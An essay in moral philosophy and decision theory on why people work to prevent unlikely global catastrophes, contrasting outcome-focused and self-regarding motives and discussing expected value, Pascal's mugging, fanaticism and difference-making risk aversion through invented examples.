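# Moral motives for working on unlikely catastrophes, and their place in advocacy

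## Two kinds of reason and three kinds of low probability

Some people spend their careers trying to prevent disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid strikes, extreme climate change, and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. For most of them, the disaster may never come, and if it does threaten, any one person's work probably won't be what stops it. Ethics and decision theory offer two kinds of reason to do this work anyway. The first is about results, since a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster can be worth more than a good chance of preventing a modest one. The second is about the person's own conduct, since they will at least have tried.

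Two hypothetical analysts, Ruth and Daniel, do the same job equally well at an organisation that presses governments to prepare for pandemics. Someone shows them convincing evidence that a post in a vaccination programme abroad would do more good. Ruth resigns, but Daniel stays because he mainly wants to be able to say, if the worst happens, "I did all I could". He could hardly say that of a pandemic if he had left to work on something else.

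Ruth acts on an *outcome-focused reason*, one that comes from how much better she can expect the world to be as a result of her act. Such a reason supports staying in the job only as long as the job does more good than the alternatives. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an older article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes this attitude. It urges readers to work on the risks of human extinction, but adds that the organisation might switch to another problem if the resources going into these risks grew a hundredfold. Similarly, *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026) compares two careers open to a first-year university student, AI safety research and founding companies to give the proceeds away, and asks only which would do more good.

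Daniel has a *self-regarding moral motive*, which is a wish about his own moral record, such as the wish to have tried or the wish not to have been complicit. This differs from ordinary self-interest. He might take a pay cut to satisfy it, so he isn't doing it for money. He would feel guilty if he left, but he wants more than peace of mind. Someone who only wanted to feel better would take a pill that removed the guilt and then leave, whereas Daniel would refuse it because he would still not have tried. He isn't seeking a reputation either, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to admire him, and he would want the same thing even if nobody ever learned what he had done.

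Daniel's motive is harder to distinguish from a sense of duty to others. A person who is owed a duty has a claim to its performance and can sometimes waive it. An official in charge of a vaccine stockpile who does her job because the public depends on her is thinking about the public, whereas Daniel is thinking about himself, though in moral terms. The two motives often occur together, and few real people have motives as unmixed as Ruth's or Daniel's. Someone may, for example, want a clean record because he believes he has duties and dreads having failed in them.

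### Motives and justifications

Ruth's work is no better founded than Daniel's, because they do the same work and the same considerations count in its favour. Philosophers distinguish *normative reasons*, which count in favour of an act, from *motivating reasons*, for which someone in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motive is disreputable, but the tax may still be right because it will reduce obesity in children. In the encyclopedia's earlier entry, *Reasons for Action* (2009), Lancelot campaigns for the rainforest only to impress Guinevere, but the campaign may still be well worth supporting.

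A person can also have a motive for doing something that nothing in fact favours. In an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, someone jumps into a canal because of a false belief. Much well-meant work could be like this. A volunteer who cares only about saving lives might work for ten years on a shelter that would not keep out fallout.

Most work against unlikely disasters will look unnecessary afterwards, even when there was good reason to do it. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who crosses a frozen lake without knowing how thick the ice is. Given what she knows, she has good reason to go carefully, even if the ice turns out to be solid. Philosophers call this a subjective reason, as distinct from an objective reason, which depends on the facts. A person who prepares for a pandemic that never comes can be defended in the same way. The volunteer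 with the useless shelter has this defence only if the flaw in the design was hard to discover.

So Daniel's motive, however sincere, neither supports nor refutes his lobbying. Whether his wish to have tried could itself count in favour of his staying is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on what a normative reason is. On the simplest of the desire-based theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, a fact gives someone a reason to act if it helps explain why the act would achieve something he desires. Daniel desires to have tried, and staying would achieve that, so on this view he has a reason to stay. Value-based theories are stricter, because they require the end to be worth achieving. Their defenders would ask what is good about Daniel's having tried, beyond any good that his trying does.

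### Three low probabilities

People who call a disaster "unlikely", or an effort against it "a long shot", may have any of three different probabilities in mind.

One is the *baseline risk*, the probability that the catastrophe happens if the agent does nothing. For large asteroids it is low, and astronomers can estimate it. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the paths of five million asteroids and comets over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. They infer that there are about 22,800 real near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. At the simulated rate, these would strike about nine times in 100,000 years, which is roughly one chance in 1,100 per decade. Three hits is a small sample, and two or four would have changed the estimate to six or twelve strikes in 100,000 years, still within the range of earlier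 studies.

A baseline risk always depends on the period it covers and on what is known. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society says there is a "100% chance" of a dangerous strike if nobody acts. He could say so because he set no date. New knowledge can change the figure within weeks. Astronomers first saw the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026), a timeline from the international network that issues asteroid warnings, shows its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passing 1% in late January 2025 and falling far below that in late February. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) puts the peak at 3.1%, for a rock 60 metres wide that could have devastated a city. The asteroid had been on the same course all along, so the astronomers tracking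 it were in the same position as the walker on the ice.

A low baseline risk does not make a danger negligible, because the number of possible victims also matters. The two are usually combined by calculating an *expected value*, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) applied this method to a particle collider. A group of physicists had declared the machine safe after calculating that the chance of its destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people then alive, this bound still allowed an expected toll of up to 120 deaths, which few people would accept from a physics experiment.

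The *chance of making the difference* is a different probability, that of the agent's own effort deciding whether the catastrophe happens. In any mass campaign this is low, however likely the danger and however good the campaign's prospects. In *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), the campaign group Ekō seeks one million signatures for a declaration that asks governments to keep powerful AI companies accountable and humans in control. Lawmakers may well heed a million people, but one signature fewer would hardly ever change their response. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, compares the decisive signature to the decisive vote, whose probability early estimates placed between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In an election with ten million voters that is one in a million at best, yet people do not usually think it deluded to vote for the public good.

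A high baseline risk does not raise this second figure. For example, astronomers are confident that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, but no one now alive has any noticeable chance of preventing it.

The chance that anyone succeeds at all can also be low, even where the danger is great and few people are working on it. Some people who work on AI see their situation this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California (MIRI 2026) holds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. MIRI has worked for more than 20 years on alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the aims its makers intend. It now writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the problem is not on track to be solved in time. Its remaining hope rests largely on an international agreement to prohibit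 the technology.

Estimates of the baseline risk from AI are far higher than those for asteroids and far less reliable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping a superhuman AI under control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Nugent and colleagues could count simulated collisions, but Hubinger's figure is an informed person's judgement, and other informed people reach very different ones.

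### The campaign example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the probabilities combine. Suppose a catastrophe that would kall all 8 billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring this decade. (That is close to the asteroid figure above, though a strike by a 140-metre object would kill far fewer.) A campaign of 1,000 people lowers the chance by 1%, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000. Multiplying that reduction of 1 in 100,000 by 8 billion lives gives an expected 80,000 lives saved, or 80 for each campaigner if shared equally. Each of them could instead take another job, perhaps in a vaccination programme, and almost certainly save 40 lives.

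The 80 lives are an expected value. The campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether it happens. Some decision theorists reject weighing options by expected value when the probabilities are this small.

80,000 Hours once made a real calculation of this kind. It guessed that 10,000 talented young people could achieve "something like a 1% reduction in the risks", and put the result at 1,000 lives saved per person. If 1% means one percentage point, a world of 10 billion people would gain 100 million expected lives, or 10,000 per worker. If it means a hundredth of the existing risk, as in the invented campaign, the gain depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

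Each person's share of the risk reduction is the baseline risk, multiplied by the fraction of it that the whole effort removes, divided by the number of people taking part. Very different efforts can give the same share. The figures below are invented.

| Effort | Baseline risk | Fraction removed | People | Equal share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign, against an unlikely disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
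| A mass petition | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| A nearly hopeless project | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million |

With 8 billion lives at stake, every row comes to 80 expected lives per person. Ruth would be indifferent between them on expected value alone, but Daniel might not be. The campaigner will probably find that there was nothing to prevent, and the signatory will probably find that her name was not needed. The member of the hopeless project has an even chance of seeing the disaster happen despite his efforts, and "I did all I could" matters most if it does.

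An equal share, however, is an average, and someone choosing a job needs to know what one more person adds. Two of Parfit's examples, which Philosophy Now retells, show how much these can differ. In one, a fifth rescuer joins four who are already enough to save a hundred people, so her share is 20 lives although she adds none. In the other, a hundred people live only if all four rescuers take part, and one of the four could instead save 50 people elsewhere on her own. Her share of the hundred is only 25, which makes leaving look better even though all hundred would die if she left.

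In that second case each of the four adds a hundred lives, so their contributions sum to 400 when only a hundred people were in danger. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a recent blog post, rightly accepts this consequence. The number of lives a person adds should guide that person's choice, and there is no reason why it should also divide up the credit. Parfit once thought that people must sometimes look beyond their own acts to the effects of what they do together. He withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), where he concluded that "we never need to appeal to these effects".

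A newcomer to a growing field usually adds less than the average member, because the first people to arrive take the most useful work. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* observed that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000. The same assumption can favour people who join early. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a "microdoom" as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and supposes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, an average of two microdooms per person. In the same model, one additional career averts 49 microdooms at the workforce's present, much smaller size.

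For the invented campaign, the comparison between the two jobs depends on the assumption chosen. If the campaign's effect grew with the square root of its membership, the thousandth member would add about 40 lives, half the average, and the two jobs would tie. If governments ignored any campaign with fewer than 1,000 members, the same person would add all 80,000 lives. As Hazem points out, this member would add nothing, however important the work, if an equally able applicant were waiting for the post. She could even do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied to Hazem that in AI safety the hard part is having a positive effect at all.

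To set these complications aside, suppose that the campaign's effect is proportional to its membership and that no one else would take a member's place, so each member adds 80 expected lives. Ruth then joins the campaign, but she would leave for the other job if the number fell to 30. Daniel also joins, and he would stay even if the number fell to 30, as long as he could still regard the campaign as a serious attempt. We cannot work out from these numbers how much he would have to do there before he could truthfully say he had done all he could.

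## Expected value and the problem of tiny probabilities

Ruth joins the campaign because she expects it to save 80 lives on average, more than the 40 she could save elsewhere. Her premises are that the catastrophe would do vast harm, that the campaign makes it slightly less likely, and that a good outcome should count in proportion to its probability. If all three are true, she should join unless another use of her time has a higher expected value.

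The size of the harm depends on who is counted. The figure of 8 billion covers only people now alive, but many who argue this way also count everyone who would otherwise have lived later. In *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Hilary Greaves said that a plausible average across scenarios is 10¹⁵ future people, or a million billion. On that figure, each campaigner's share is worth ten million lives, far more than the vaccination job would save.

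The second premise needs care because an effort can lower the risk of catastrophe and still do harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero. This would add about 1% to the expected value of the future, but the government's authoritarian control would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable.

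Philosophers dispute the third premise most. *Expected Utility Maximization* (Carlsmith and Balasubramanian) states it as a general rule of choice, and *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) describes its two standard defences. One is that in the long run, if someone takes enough independent gambles, the average result will almost certainly come close to the expected value. The other is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency chooses as if maximising the expectation of some measure of value. That measure need not be the number of lives, so a person could satisfy the axioms and still give saving 8 billion lives much less than 8 billion times the weight of saving one.

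Most people accept reasoning like Ruth's when they think about elections. Suppose that ten million people vote, that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and that the better candidate would make each of the country's 20 million inhabitants £100 better off. The total benefit would be £2 billion, so a vote for that candidate is worth £200 to the public in expectation, a good return on the hour it takes to vote. In a country ten times as large, the chance would be a tenth as big but the total benefit would be ten times as big, so the vote would still be worth £200.

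In this example, only the voter's own influence is improbable. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that either candidate may well win whether or not she votes, and that her vote only shifts the odds. He thinks that work against human extinction has the same structure. If so, it is misleading to call that work "a tiny chance of saving the world", because it makes a small change to a risk that is not itself tiny. The campaign is still a harder case than the vote, because it takes years of Ruth's life and because researchers can count close elections but have no record of human extinctions.

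### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The same arithmetic leads to absurd results in other cases. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying. But if she gives his threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real and he threatens a quadrillion people, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If she thinks the threat is less likely, he can name a larger number. She can justify refusing on expected value only if her confidence in the threat falls at least as fast as the number rises.

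Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that such a gamble can be worth taking however small the chance of success. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, a chance of that probability at some large enough good is better than the finite good for certain. Anyone who maximises expected lives, with no limit on how many lives could be at stake, must accept this view. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on utilitarianism.net, gives the example of a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. Its expected value is ten lives, so it ranks above a charity that is certain to save one.

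Arguments about real risks can lead to equally extreme conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Tarsney quotes, estimated that a future interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. Someone who thought this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right would still value a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing such a future at 10²⁰ lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

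Most people want to refuse gambles like these, but it is hard to say where to stop. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every view has one of three unwelcome implications. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the difficulty with a story about a person with one year to live. The devil offers her ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. She agrees. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every offer looks better than the last. After she accepts the ten-thousandth offer, her chance of surviving the day is about 1 in 22,000.

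If she accepts every offer, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, and she will almost certainly die at once. If she stops somewhere, she is timid, because she turns down a life ten times as long to avoid lowering her chance of living on by one thousandth. Otherwise, she can say that each offer was better than the one before but the last was not better than the first, which means denying that "better than" is transitive.

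### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion. He concedes that it is counterintuitive but puts little trust in intuitions about small probabilities such as 10⁻²⁶. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

His main argument is that refusing has worse implications. Suppose that Ruth would not give up saving 40 people for certain in exchange for a 1 in 100 million chance of saving any number of people, however large. She might still give up saving one person for certain. Multiplying all the stakes by 40 would then change her choice, although the two choices have the same structure and a fortieth life is worth as much as the first. If she would not give up even the smallest certain benefit, there must be two probabilities, as close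 together as one likes, such that no benefit at the lower one, even saving billions of lives, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Some people try to avoid fanaticism by denying that value can grow without limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, and rejects trading it for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better outcome would be. This refusal makes sense if value has a ceiling. But additional lives then count for less the more good there already is, so whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Wilkinson finds absurd.

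A ceiling on value does not reliably keep long shots from outweighing surer benefits either. Tarsney considers someone who thinks that humanity will probably survive and reach a future near the ceiling. Saving one life adds almost nothing to a world that is already almost as good as possible, so a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may still outweigh saving that life.

### Ignoring small probabilities

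A more direct remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton objects that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility are very likely to end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

He also rejects the long-run defence because people live only once. As Wilkinson reports the argument, nobody lives long enough to repeat a long shot until it succeeds. An altruist likewise has only one career. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics than in prudence, because how the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that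 all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the best expected value to be chosen consistently across a long series of decisions.

That reply works for a thousand donors who each fund a different medical trial, but not for the 1,000 campaigners, because they are all betting on the same event. Humanity could not rely on repeating the bet either. The campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so it would take about 100,000 such campaigns, on average, to prevent one. With a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each time, humanity would almost certainly die out long before completing that many.

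So Monton is right that appealing to the long run does not help here. But this does not show that a small chance counts for nothing when it comes only once. A patient who will have a single operation still has reason to prefer the surgeon whose patients die less often.

Ignoring small probabilities also creates problems. Suppose that Ruth ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10 million. The chance of the catastrophe happening this decade is 1 in 1,000, well above her threshold. But a decade has about 88,000 hours, so the chance that it begins in any particular hour is only about 1 in 88 million. If she considers each hour as a separate possibility, she ignores them all.

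The philosopher Petra Kosonen, whom Tarsney cites, objects that simple forms of discounting also conflict with dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. If two vaccination jobs were identical except that one carried an extra 1 in 100 million chance of averting the catastrophe, Ruth's rule would give her no reason to prefer that one. She could fix this by letting the chances she ignores break ties, but they would still never outweigh anything else.

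### Which probability to ignore

Ruth must also decide which of several probabilities to compare with her threshold. Her own chance of making the difference is 1 in 100 million. If she treats that as zero, she takes the vaccination job. The other 999 campaigners can reason the same way, which would leave the campaign with no members. Together they would save 40,000 lives in their other jobs but give up an expected 80,000.

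The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to what the group does, but nothing determines which group to judge. The campaign as a whole lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is well above the threshold, so under that rule its members should take it seriously. But five people whose tiny campaign fell below the threshold could also pass by describing themselves as part of the worldwide effort against pandemics. The mugger's victim could similarly count herself among all the people whom such strangers might ever approach.

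Judging only the group's chance of success also ignores what one more person adds. In Parfit's case of the fifth rescuer, the rescue is well worth carrying out, but the fifth rescuer contributes nothing to it. Ruth could combine the two tests, using the group's chance to decide whether the project deserves attention and her own undiscounted contribution to decide whether to join. That would sustain a worthwhile campaign without overstaffing it, though she would still have to use judgement to decide who counts as part of the group.

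A more sophisticated rule, *tail discounting*, applies to the whole range of ways the world might turn out. Ruth would treat the very worst outcomes, up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 10,000, as no worse than the outcome at the cut-off, and the very best as no better. If the catastrophe is the worst thing that could happen, its probability of about 1 in 1,000 is well above the cut-off, so the rule makes no difference to the value of the campaign. She would ignore a catastrophe with a baseline risk of one in a million. Tarsney and Kosonen both observe that tail discounting does little to restrain fanaticism when the catastrophe has a substantial probability, however little anyone can do about it.

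To avoid fanaticism completely, Ruth would have to ignore small *changes* in probability, whatever the baseline. Tarsney proves that any such rule produces cyclic preferences. Suppose that she would always accept 40 extra lives in return for a 1 in 100 million increase in the chance of losing 8 billion. After 100 million of these trades, she has gained 4 billion lives and made the loss of 8 billion certain. She preferred each step to the one before, but she prefers her starting point to the final result.

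Tarsney admits that such a circle may be too long for anyone to complete. A person who ignored only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ could avoid any circle of fewer than 10¹⁵ steps. But societies make many decisions that each add a little risk, and always ignoring those risks could make disaster nearly inevitable.

He recommends a middle position to people who dislike fanaticism. They may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a tiny shift in the odds, and choose either, as long as a series of choices does not take them all the way round the circle. On this view, Ruth can refuse the mugger without being irrational, and she can also join the campaign. However, she will sometimes get no guidance from decision theory.

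### How uncertainty about the world changes the comparison

Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to separate ordinary long shots from extreme ones without a threshold. It relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle that we should avoid dominated options is much weaker than maximising expected value, and few people would reject it.

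Considered in isolation, the campaign does not dominate the vaccination job, because the job gives Ruth a far better chance of saving at least 40 lives. But Ruth cares about how good the world is as a whole, and she is very unsure how much good it contains apart from what she does. Tarsney shows that this background uncertainty can change the result.

Forty extra lives lift the total amount of good past a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by 40 lives or fewer, while 8 billion extra lives do so if it would have fallen short by anything up to 8 billion. If Ruth's uncertainty is spread evenly enough over a wide enough range, the second situation is about 200 million times as likely as the first. The chance that the campaign depends on her is only 1 in 100 million, so dividing 200 million by 100 million makes her about twice as likely to lift the total past that level by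 joining the campaign as by taking the job. If the campaign has the advantage at every level, it dominates.

For this to work at every level, very high and very low totals must not be too improbable. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually thick tails, meets this condition. If Ruth's uncertainty has that shape, the campaign dominates as long as she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that her central estimate of the total is off by more than 5 billion lives, which is a modest amount of doubt about the whole universe. For a gamble with the same expected value but a 10⁻³⁰ probability of success, the figure rises to about 5 × 10³¹ lives.

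Rationality would therefore require taking some ordinary long shots but leave the most extreme ones optional. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks realistic uncertainty about inhabited planets is wide enough to require taking many gambles with a 1 in a billion chance of success, and probably some with a much lower chance. The campaign's chance of 1 in 100 million is higher than 1 in a billion.

It is odd that Ruth's choice of job should depend on her doubts about distant planets, and Wilkinson uses this oddity to argue for fanaticism. He imagines someone who rejects fanaticism and is uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is of the right kind, stochastic dominance requires her to accept a gamble that she would otherwise refuse. Yet she knows that if she spent years studying the Indus civilisation and settled the question, she would refuse the gamble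 whatever she found. Fanatics avoid this inconsistency because they accept the gamble both before and after the research. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a related argument against later critics.

This way of defending long shots works only for people who want the world to be better, regardless of who improves it. Someone who cares about how much good he does himself can't appeal to the background, because what happens on other planets isn't part of the good he does.

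### Whether the risks are really so small

Many people who work on catastrophes, including Yudkowsky, who devised the mugging, think that most of this debate does not apply to them. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* he wrote, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". He meant that nobody should defend work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge impact, because he thought that some dangers are not improbable and that anyone working on a danger with a tiny probability should look for a more probable one.

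A commenter asked whether it was then a mistake to give $100 to MIRI because of the tiny chance that the money would decide the outcome. Yudkowsky thought not, because each extra dollar adds only a tiny probability of success to any large project that either succeeds or fails. In his view, the reasoning would be Pascalian only if the whole route to survival had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the prize to shut down discussion of alternatives. This is the combined test again, using the whole project's chance of success to decide whether to take it seriously.

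If the danger from AI is as great as Yudkowsky believes, his reply defends work on AI better than it defends the invented campaign. The campaign's chance of success is 1 in 100,000, and according to a reply in the same discussion, a one-off chance of 0.1% is usually small enough to ignore. Other people take much smaller chances seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the risk of a "planet killer" asteroid between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and observes that most people are glad someone is dealing with it.

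Seat belts are another common example, since the chance that one will save a life on any given journey is very small. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing one is not fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. Drivers make almost no effort to reduce a risk that builds up over a lifetime of journeys, whereas Ruth is giving up 40 lives that she could almost certainly save.

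When probabilities are extremely small, we can only guess whether an action would help or harm. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that someone who takes seriously a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future must also consider every equally remote possibility, such as delaying a stranger on his way home and so changing which child he conceives. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue similarly that there are many other unlikely ways in which keeping the five dollars might bring a vast reward, and that these can cancel out the mugger's offer. This is the best practical reason to ignore the mugger. It doesn't apply to pandemics, because there is evidence about which measures make them less likely.

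### Whether anyone can estimate them

The argument that work on AI is not fanatical because the risk is high depends heavily on estimates of that risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no figure like Evan Hubinger's is reliable enough to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases or a well-tested theory, but they argue that neither exists for extinction by AI, so these estimates are only expressions of how someone feels about the question.

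Experts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about new technology. The discussion under Yudkowsky's post concerns the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", explained that he meant about 10%, and built the first reactor within a few years. A commenter there also mentions commercial fusion power, which forecasters have placed about 30 years away since the mid-20th century.

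An estimate broken into steps still depends on judgement. One participant estimated that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, had about a 5% chance of working by multiplying the probabilities of four things that must all go right. Yudkowsky objected that listing the ways a plan can fail, without the alternative ways it can succeed, will push any estimate down. Estimates of catastrophe can be skewed in the same way. A sceptic can lower the estimated chance that AI kills everyone by listing ten things that must all happen first, while a worried person can raise it by listing ten separate ways it could happen.

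Errors of this size could change Ruth's decision. If the baseline risk is really 1 in 10,000, her place in the campaign is worth 8 expected lives and she should take the other job, which is worth 40. If the risk is 1 in 100, her place is worth 800. But when she counts 10¹⁵ future people, she can be wrong by a factor of 100,000 and her place is still worth 100 lives, so almost no evidence about pandemics could change her mind.

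David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised many of these calculations, argues that a high estimate of extinction risk also undermines the claim that the future is so valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that average to 4.1 centuries. If the risk is instead 1% per century, the average is 99 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises it to 99.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases, because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but shortens the future it protects.

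People who believe in an astronomically valuable future can answer that the risk will not stay constant. If this period is unusually dangerous and humanity will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century could be worth as much as a very long future. Ruth would then need evidence for a second forecast, that the danger will fall to almost nothing and stay there for thousands of centuries, and nobody has a record from which to estimate that either. Her case is stronger if she counts only the 8 billion people now alive, because that requires no forecast about later centuries, though she still has to estimate the baseline risk to within a factor of two.

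## Wanting to make the difference oneself

Ruth wants fewer people to die and does not mind who saves them. Many people who choose their work on moral grounds say they want to make a difference, which is not quite the same aim. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024) argues that the two aims sometimes lead to different choices, for example between preventing an unlikely catastrophe and doing more reliable good.

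They use *benevolence* to mean a concern to promote the good. A purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. A person with a *difference-making preference* prefers whichever option lets her make the bigger improvement herself. Everyone can share the benevolent aim, but the difference-making aim is agent-relative, meaning that it refers to the person who has it. Two campaigners who agree about what would be good still want different things if each wants to be the one who stops the pandemic.

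### The pond and the landslide

Jacinta and Abdullah are each passing a pond when they see a child in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would be the better one. Jacinta wants to be the rescuer, so she jumps in before he can. She has a larger direct effect on the child than if she had stood back, but the child has a worse rescuer.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that Jacinta's preference is not benevolent. They also think it is morally inappropriate, because benevolence should be the main concern when a child is drowning. They allow that direct involvement may matter in other cases, as it does in Bernard Williams's account of integrity. People can make the same mistake when choosing a career. In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves describes an animal lover who is drawn to working in a shelter. If she took a job in a bank and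 gave away half her salary, she could pay for three shelter workers.

A better way to measure the difference someone makes is to compare how good things are if she acts with how good they would have been if she had done nothing. By this measure, Jacinta makes less of a difference by jumping in than by letting Abdullah do it, so if she wanted to make the biggest difference, she would stay on the bank.

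Even this version can conflict with benevolence. Jon hears of a landslide in a nearby town and plans to help. If the disaster is severe, 20 people will die without him and 14 with him. If it is mild, three will die without him and one with him. Jon hopes that it is severe, because he would then save six people instead of two, even though 13 more people would die. The paper points out how strange this would be if the life at stake were his own. Nobody would prefer a disease that takes 14 years off his life after treatment to one that takes one year, just because treatment restores six years in the first case and two in the second.

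However, Jon's wish cannot make him act badly. He has no control over the landslide, and if he did, any extra deaths he caused would count against the difference he made. The wish does affect how he takes news about the risk. If scientists discovered that the catastrophe in the campaign example had a baseline risk of 1 in a million rather than 1 in 1,000, Ruth would be delighted and look for other work, but a campaigner like Jon would be disappointed.

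### Caution about one's own contribution

Under uncertainty, the conflict can affect what people choose. Someone who simply maximises the expected size of the difference she makes will still choose as Ruth does, but someone who is averse to risk may not. A person who is risk-averse about money prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150. *Difference-making risk aversion* is the same attitude towards the amount of good one does oneself.

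Two of the paper's examples show how natural this attitude is. Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is considering two charities, one that distributes malaria bednets and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks the first is slightly better on average, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. He is tempted to split the money, since that cuts his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%. Evie, who also has $1,000, accepts that reducing the risk of human extinction has the higher expected value. But the chance that her donation would decide whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she gives to global health instead.

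Their caution does not reduce the risk the world faces, though both would probably say they are avoiding risk. Mustafa's two charities have many other donors, so humanity's donations are already spread between them whatever he does with his $1,000. Someone who was cautious about how well the world goes would give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which include extinction. Greaves and colleagues think this kind of caution could well strengthen the case for Evie's other option, though they say it could also weaken it.

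They then describe a case, "Swap and sweeten", in which the cautious choice is plainly worse for the world. Someone is about to flip a fair coin, and the agent must choose between A and B. The numbers are units of goodness, and *x* is a small positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The world if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The world if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| The world if she chooses B | 10 | 20 + *x* |
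| The difference she makes with A | 10 | 10 |
| The difference she makes with B | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20 units of goodness, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or slightly more than 20. Their better results come on opposite sides of the same coin flip, but nobody is better off because the good result came with heads rather than tails. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach the highest, so it stochastically dominates A. The authors argue that a purely benevolent person must therefore prefer B.

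The last two rows look very different. With A, the agent is certain to add 10 units, while with B she has an even chance of adding nothing. If she is at all averse to risk in the difference she makes, and *x* is small enough, she will choose A.

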